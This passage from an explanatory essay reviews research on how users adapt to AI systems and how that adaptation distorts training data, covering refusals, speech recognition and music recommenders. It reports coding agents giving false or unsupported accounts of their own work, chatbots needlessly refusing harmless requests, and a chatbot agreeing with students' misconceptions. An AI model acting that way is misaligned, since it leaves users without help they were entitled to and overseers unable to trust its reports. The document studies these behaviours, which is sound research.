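Refusals are much easier to notice than flattery, but they are fairly rare in public chatbot records. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up around 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and under 1% in WildChat. Some happen because the model mistakes a harmless request for a risky one. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support said such mistakes left them feeling frustrated, insulted or watched.

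*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students soon learned to predict when the chatbot would say that a request was beyond its limits. Some reworded the request and carried on, while others did not. Those who reworded got no help from the chatbot in working out what it would accept.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal leads people to end a conversation. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and accept an almost identical one from someone else. If the refusal is due to chance, comparing the two people shows its effect. Kireyev applied this idea to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and measured whether each user sent another message after the first reply.

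Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying again.

An average near zero could therefore result from some people giving up and others trying harder. The study also can't show how people respond to needless refusals, because it covered all requests that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. Someone who leaves after a refusal may still get the answer elsewhere, though this takes some extra time.

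Chatbots could spare users some of this effort by giving partial answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and Zhao, 2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in which giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The users' motives had little effect on how they felt about the response.

### What a user's silence means

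Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan, and the user thanks it and leaves. The log doesn't show how he took the praise. He may have compensated by discounting it and asking an accountant. He may have believed the praise, or he may have known it was flattery and enjoyed it anyway.

There is evidence that all three happen. The Reddit users who skimmed past compliments or checked answers with another chatbot were compensating in ways that wouldn't appear in ChatGPT's records.

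Some people don't notice a chatbot's flaws. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to correct faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. One tended to agree with their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% said they had noticed no difference, and on average the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. They were novices working on a hard task, so experts might well have noticed more.

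Some people notice faults in a chatbot's answers and accept them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate a series of 18 chatbot responses. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, yet they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The researchers had chosen the questions, so a false answer had no consequences for the participants. They might have been less satisfied with false answers about their own medication.

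Positive ratings from users are also inconclusive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could have weakened people's control over their own beliefs or decisions, and found that users tended to rate them favourably. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better conversation.

To tell these cases apart in a log, researchers would first need to check the answer without relying on the user's reaction. This is easiest with coding agents, because their logs include the commands they ran and the results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of the agents' reports on their own work with such records and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Such claims are closer to misalignment than to a missing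 ability, since an agent can report honestly that it hasn't finished or tested something.

In a separate set of cases, a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

To help reveal how people compensate for a chatbot's limits, a log would also need to show whether they edited an answer, used it unchanged or looked for a second opinion. It should include their custom instructions too, since a user may have told the chatbot months earlier not to flatter them. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude, because transcripts don't show what they did next. But asking someone whether an answer was wrong may make them notice a fault they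 had missed.

Researchers could turn that problem into an experiment by using an independent check to find a fault, pointing it out to a random half of the affected users, and comparing what the two groups did next.

| The silent user | Without being told of the fault | After being told |
|---|---|---|
| Is compensating | Corrects the answer or checks it elsewhere | Does much the same |
| Has not noticed | Uses the answer unchanged | Corrects or drops it |
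| Does not mind | Uses the answer unchanged | Still uses it unchanged |

Some people would not fit the table well, such as a user who minds the fault but is too busy to correct it. A short interview could identify them. The company would also have to track what people do outside the chat. It should do this only with their consent, and those who agree may not be typical. If the fault could cause serious harm, the company should tell everyone affected straight away and abandon the comparison.

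## How adapted behaviour enters training data

Companies use records of people's behaviour to train their next models. A training example usually pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the developer wants the system to learn. People who adapt to a system can change either one. For example, a speaker might drop her dialect, which changes the input, or a listener might press "like" on a song he dislikes because he hopes to get more from the same band, which changes the label.

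### From a request to a retrained model

Suppose dialect speakers want something from a voice assistant 1,000 times in a week. They don't ask 200 of those times, because they expect it to fail. Of the other 800 requests, they restate 600 in standard speech and make 200 in their ordinary dialect. As with model A in the earlier invented example, the software gets 5% of the restated requests and 30% of the dialect requests wrong. The developer can't afford to have people transcribe every recording, so it keeps the requests that seem to have succeeded and uses the software's own transcripts as labels.

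| Stage | In ordinary dialect | Restated in standard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Requests people made | 200 | 600 |
| Requests kept as training examples | 140 | 570 |

Only about 20% of the training examples from these speakers are in the dialect they would normally use. Every label is correct, but the examples misrepresent how these people talk. They also leave out the 60 dialect requests that the software got wrong, which would have been the most useful for improving it. There is no record of the 200 requests that the speakers never made.

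Chatbot developers often have no single right answer to use as a label, so in RLHF they train a second model on people's comparisons of outputs and use it to reward the chatbot. More information can be lost here, because raters can choose only between outputs the system has produced. Someone comparing two clumsy answers in Papiamentu can pick the better one, but the comparison won't record that both were poor.

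Retraining on such data can make a model worse. It can also keep a performatively stable model in use when people would be better off with another, as with the two speech recognisers.

### Natural speech missing from the logs

In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023) explains that recordings from Google's products rarely contained natural African American English from Black users, who had learned to change their voices for the software. Heldreth leads a research team at Google and also worked on the earlier diary study of Black users.

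Google tried to find African American English in its existing data with dialect classifiers, programs that estimate which variety of a language someone is speaking. But a classifier can't find dialect that speakers have taken out of their speech. Google's privacy rules also limited what it could collect. It therefore paid for new recordings through Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington.

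In 2025, Howard University announced that researchers had collected 600 hours of speech from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may license them, and Google can use them to improve its products. The people who ran the project belonged to the communities they recorded, whereas companies had often left such work to outside contractors. This probably matters for both trust and data quality, since people may also adjust their speech for a stranger with a microphone.

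Neither organisation's announcement gives a figure for how rare natural African American English was in Google's data. Some of the shortage could have other causes, such as speakers giving up on voice assistants or classifiers missing dialect. Still, the explanation fits the diary study, in which nearly all participants said they changed how they spoke.

No published test seems to show how much the new recordings have reduced recognition errors, perhaps partly because access to them has been limited. WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black* (2025) reports that Howard planned to share the data with other historically Black colleges first, and that it was unclear when other companies might get a licence. In November 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* still relied on an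 older public collection of interviews, with about 160 hours of speech from 222 main speakers.

### Likes meant for the algorithm

Recommendation systems learn from likes, skips and listening time. Developers usually assume that these reactions depend only on the song or video, not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built.

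The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. For everyone, the player chose songs at random from the charts of 16 genres, whatever the listener did, so any difference between the groups came from what the researchers had told them.

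Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. Others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read neither. Cen and colleagues report that the likes group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the listening-time group. (Their reported averages, 11.7 and 6.4 songs per session, give a ratio of about 1.8.) The group that read neither statement was roughly midway between the other two.

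The researchers also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, while the others read that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs per session, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and clicked other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song, perhaps to give the algorithm more information.

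People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Someone who has just read that likes matter might press the like button to be helpful. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain most of their results. The listening-time group used likes less than the group without information, though its instructions didn't mention likes. People expecting recommendations clicked more on controls, though nobody had told them the researchers were counting those clicks. Each person also saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they had little to compare it with. Among people expecting recommendations, the reaction also varied with age, as those under 35 mainly skipped more, while older people clicked more on the other controls.

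These arguments make simple obedience unlikely, but they leave some doubt about the motive. People who expect a personal reward may simply pay more attention to the task. Information about the algorithm also changed behaviour about as much in people who expected recommendations as in those who didn't, although it should have mattered more to the first group if everyone was trying to improve their own recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that people carry over habits from services such as Spotify. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's beliefs about an algorithm change the data than of why this happens.

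A survey at the end of the study supports the idea that people also steer real services. Participants described whether they had ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These percentages are rough because the question encouraged such stories and ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions that often disagreed, but the stories themselves are clear enough. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the study but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they didn't press "like" on songs they enjoyed, so that similar artists wouldn't fill their feeds.

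This makes it hard to compare two algorithms by counting likes. Suppose that listeners using an old algorithm like ten songs an hour, all because they enjoy them. With a new one they enjoy only seven, but they also like five others to steer it towards something better. The number of likes rises from ten to 12, so the company adopts the worse algorithm.

People also change their choices when the resulting system will serve others. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* reports five experiments that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, these people were more likely to hold out for a fair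 share, even when it cost them a few dollars. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that the training had ended.

Whether this harms the data depends on what the developer wants to learn. These choices are a biased record of how people normally bargain, but they may be a better guide than normal behaviour to how an AI ought to divide money, because people gave up some of their own money to set an example. A developer would need to know whether its data showed people's normal behaviour or the example they wanted to set.

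### Praise that depends on the learner

A person's standards can also shift as a system improves. Someone teaching a dog to come when called may at first praise it for turning round, but scold it for doing only that once it usually comes halfway. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern when people trained artificial agents with numerical feedback. The scores depended on the agent's policy, or how it behaved at the time.

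Reinforcement learning has a quantity that works in much the same way, called the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. As a simplified example, suppose turning round is worth 5. Its advantage is +3 if the dog's usual behaviour is worth 2, and −3 if that behaviour is worth 8. A program that treated both scores as fixed properties of turning round would average them to zero, as if turning round made no difference.

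COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, avoids this mistake by treating each score as an advantage, a judgement of the action relative to what the agent was doing at the time. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that this leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, and used the method to teach a wheeled robot several behaviours. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that COACH lets trainers praise a mediocre action while it is still progress and criticise it later.

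However, trainers may not all give feedback this way. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered scores that reflect an action's advantage, its immediate reward, or whether the trainer wanted the agent to take it. They found that COACH could perform poorly with any of these, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. The proof helps when a developer doesn't know which kind of score a trainer is giving, though real people may mix them or change over time.

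The same problem could affect ratings of consumer products. Someone who expects little of a voice assistant may give it four stars for getting a simple request right, then a year later give a better version three stars for the same thing. If the developer pools the ratings, identical behaviour has two labels. Asking people to compare two outputs should reduce the problem, since they judge both by the same standard. A developer who wants to use older ratings safely would at least need to have recorded which version each person was using and how long they had used it.

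### Teaching raters to fit the algorithm

A developer can teach people to give feedback that suits an algorithm, rather than designing the algorithm around the feedback they already give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF infers what people want from what they choose, using a mathematical assumption about how the two are connected, called a preference model. If that assumption is wrong, the system can learn the wrong goal even when people answer sincerely.

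Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. Each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. The most common preference model assumes that people compare the points earned within each route, which researchers call its partial return. For routes σ₁ and σ₂ it gives

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two partial returns. Another model replaces the partial return with regret, the number of points a route loses compared with the best possible decisions, and predicts that people prefer the route with less of it.

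In an invented example, the models predict opposite preferences between two routes. The van starts ten moves from its destination, and each route takes three moves. Route A collects a coin but ends 13 moves away, while route B collects nothing and ends seven moves away. Route A earns −2 points and route B earns −3, so the partial-return model gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. But the best possible total from the start is 40 points, which the van can still reach after B. After A, it can reach only 35, so the regret model gives a 99% chance that people prefer B.

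Now suppose someone chooses B because it is the sensible way to go, but the algorithm assumes they chose by partial return. Both routes made three moves, so their points differ only by the coin, and the algorithm will tend to learn that coins are bad.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing answers closer to a chosen model. They displayed each route's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to consider partial return, or which reflected better decision-making to encourage them to consider regret. They had told all the participants what every object was worth, so they could check whether the algorithm recovered those values well enough to drive the van almost perfectly.

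| Intervention | Target model | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
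| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Displaying the figures worked well, but a real developer can't do it, because calculating them requires knowing the reward the algorithm is supposed to discover. The other methods are practical, but the evidence for them is weaker. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged improvements in the learned reward by comparing curves, without a formal test. In another experiment, where tunnels moved the van to random places, new questions didn't bring answers significantly closer to the intended models, and the effects on the learned reward were mixed.

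Training people to use partial return in the same game made their answers conform to it but led to a worse reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability, the problem that several different rewards can fit the same answers. For example, adding 2 points to every move changes no comparison between two unfinished routes of equal length, but it completely changes the best behaviour. A van that now earns a point for each move should drive around forever instead of making its delivery. People can therefore follow the assumed model perfectly and still not provide the information that the algorithm needs.

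The opposite happened when people learned about regret in one game and then gave preferences in another. Their answers fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, yet the learned reward improved. These participants reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned about partial return, and the researchers suspect that the calculations tired them. The control group's answers were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

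Like Palm's designers with Graffiti, the researchers asked people to learn a code that the machine could read. The effort may be worthwhile if raters are paid and the system learns what they really want. But close agreement between trained raters and a preference model is poor evidence that the model describes people in general. A rater who has learned to judge outputs by a formula might also ignore something she values that the formula omits. This was unlikely on the grid, where the researchers had defined everything of value, but it could happen when people judge an AI agent's work. Most chatbot training compares single answers, for which these preference models hardly differ, so the results are more relevant to long tasks.

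### Learning from corrections in chatbot logs

People who correct a chatbot supply information that a rating would miss. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet. The chatbot replies with a full sentence, and the user points out that they asked for only one word.

The method in that paper uses the correction without asking anyone to rate the answer. The model calculates how likely it was to write each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer, then calculates this again with the user's follow-up included. The training signal for token yᵢ is

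log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)

where π is the model's probability, x the conversation up to the answer, o the follow-up and y₍<i₎ the part of the answer already written. Suppose that the model gave the unwanted word "water" a probability of 60% before seeing the complaint and 6% after. The signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely next time. If the method works as intended, later users won't need to complain.

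Research has produced conflicting results on how useful such follow-ups are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of people's feedback improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual way of measuring improvement understates the value of the feedback.

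Researchers took 1,000 cases from public chatbot conversations in which a user had corrected, questioned or rephrased something. They used two models to try to improve the chatbot's answers, both with and without the user's feedback. They also made 2,000 artificial cases by putting a mistake into a good answer, such as swapping cause and effect, and adding simulated feedback about it.

| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
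|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Deliberate mistakes, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberate mistakes, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. For the real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases from the larger model and 54% from the smaller one. A developer who used such a judge to filter training data would throw away many of the corrections that the model couldn't have made by itself.

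The results for deliberate mistakes are more reliable than those for real conversations. Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgements agreed well with human checks on the deliberate mistakes but only weakly on the real cases. For real conversations, "fixed" also meant that the new answer did what the user had asked, which favours the version whose writer had seen the request. Users can also be wrong, so a chatbot that learns to satisfy everyone who objects may learn to flatter people by giving in when they are mistaken.

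Some corrections apply only to the person who made them. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan, but other users asking for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. A model classified 47.9% of the real feedback as applicable to all users asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

Filtering can also remove signs that someone has given up. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a model to turn people's replies into rules for better answers, but tells it to ignore any reply that moves on to a new question. This is sensible because a new question usually gives little information about how to improve the old answer. But the developer would learn nothing from people who change the subject because the system hasn't understood them, as some of the older smart-speaker users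 did.

All these methods depend on people who push back, so they miss invisible failures, which made up most of the failures detected in WildChat. A chatbot trained on corrections might also improve most at the harder tasks that skilled users tend to bring.

### What could repair the data

Collecting unadapted data is the best-supported approach so far, though most of the evidence comes from people whose disabilities affect their speech. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025), led from the University of Illinois, shared recordings of such speech with 22 teams and reported large reductions in word error rate. In 2023, Google Research described a speech model adapted with recordings of disordered speech. Its word error rate was 37% lower than an older model's on real conversation and 53% lower on prompted speech. The new model was more than 16 times as large, so the recordings alone can't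 explain the improvement, but it also outperformed the other models in the comparison.

These results make it likely that Howard's recordings could help with African American English. To find out, a developer could train the same recogniser with and without them, then test both versions on natural conversation from new speakers. The test should also include some ordinary requests to a device, since people may still speak carefully when making them.

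Repeated attempts are easier to record, because companies already have much of the data. When someone rewords a request three times before it works, the developer can pair the first wording with the final answer and train the system to understand that wording the first time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support using rephrasings and corrections to improve answers, but the researchers revised individual answers and didn't retrain a model. Abandoned attempts are harder to use, because people also leave when they are satisfied. A short follow-up with a random sample of people who leave could help to distinguish those who gave up from those who were satisfied. These methods can't recover requests that people never made.

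Varying the system at random can reveal adaptation that isn't visible in ordinary logs. Cen and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing what people believed about the algorithm. A music service could do something similar without misleading anyone. It could switch off learning in randomly chosen sessions, tell listeners that nothing they did in those sessions would affect their recommendations, and compare their likes with those from normal sessions. The difference would suggest how many likes people give to influence the algorithm, although people might also stop bothering to press the button.

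A speech recognition developer could give a random group of dialect speakers a model that understands them better and see whether they stop restating their requests. The trial would have to last long enough for old habits to fade. Companies often test new versions on random groups of users, but none of the studies described here tested whether data from such a trial leads to a better model for people who had been adapting. The trial would also give some people a worse system for a time, which would be hard to justify for medical advice.

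Asking people about effort can uncover work that leaves no record, such as the rehearsed commands and avoided words in the diary studies. The best time to ask is probably just after the event, as in a diary. An assistant could occasionally ask whether the user had changed how they would normally say something, and the developer could compare the answers with the recordings. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding such answers to a training objective produces a better system. As the two recognisers showed, the developer would also need unadapted speech or a trial of the alternative.
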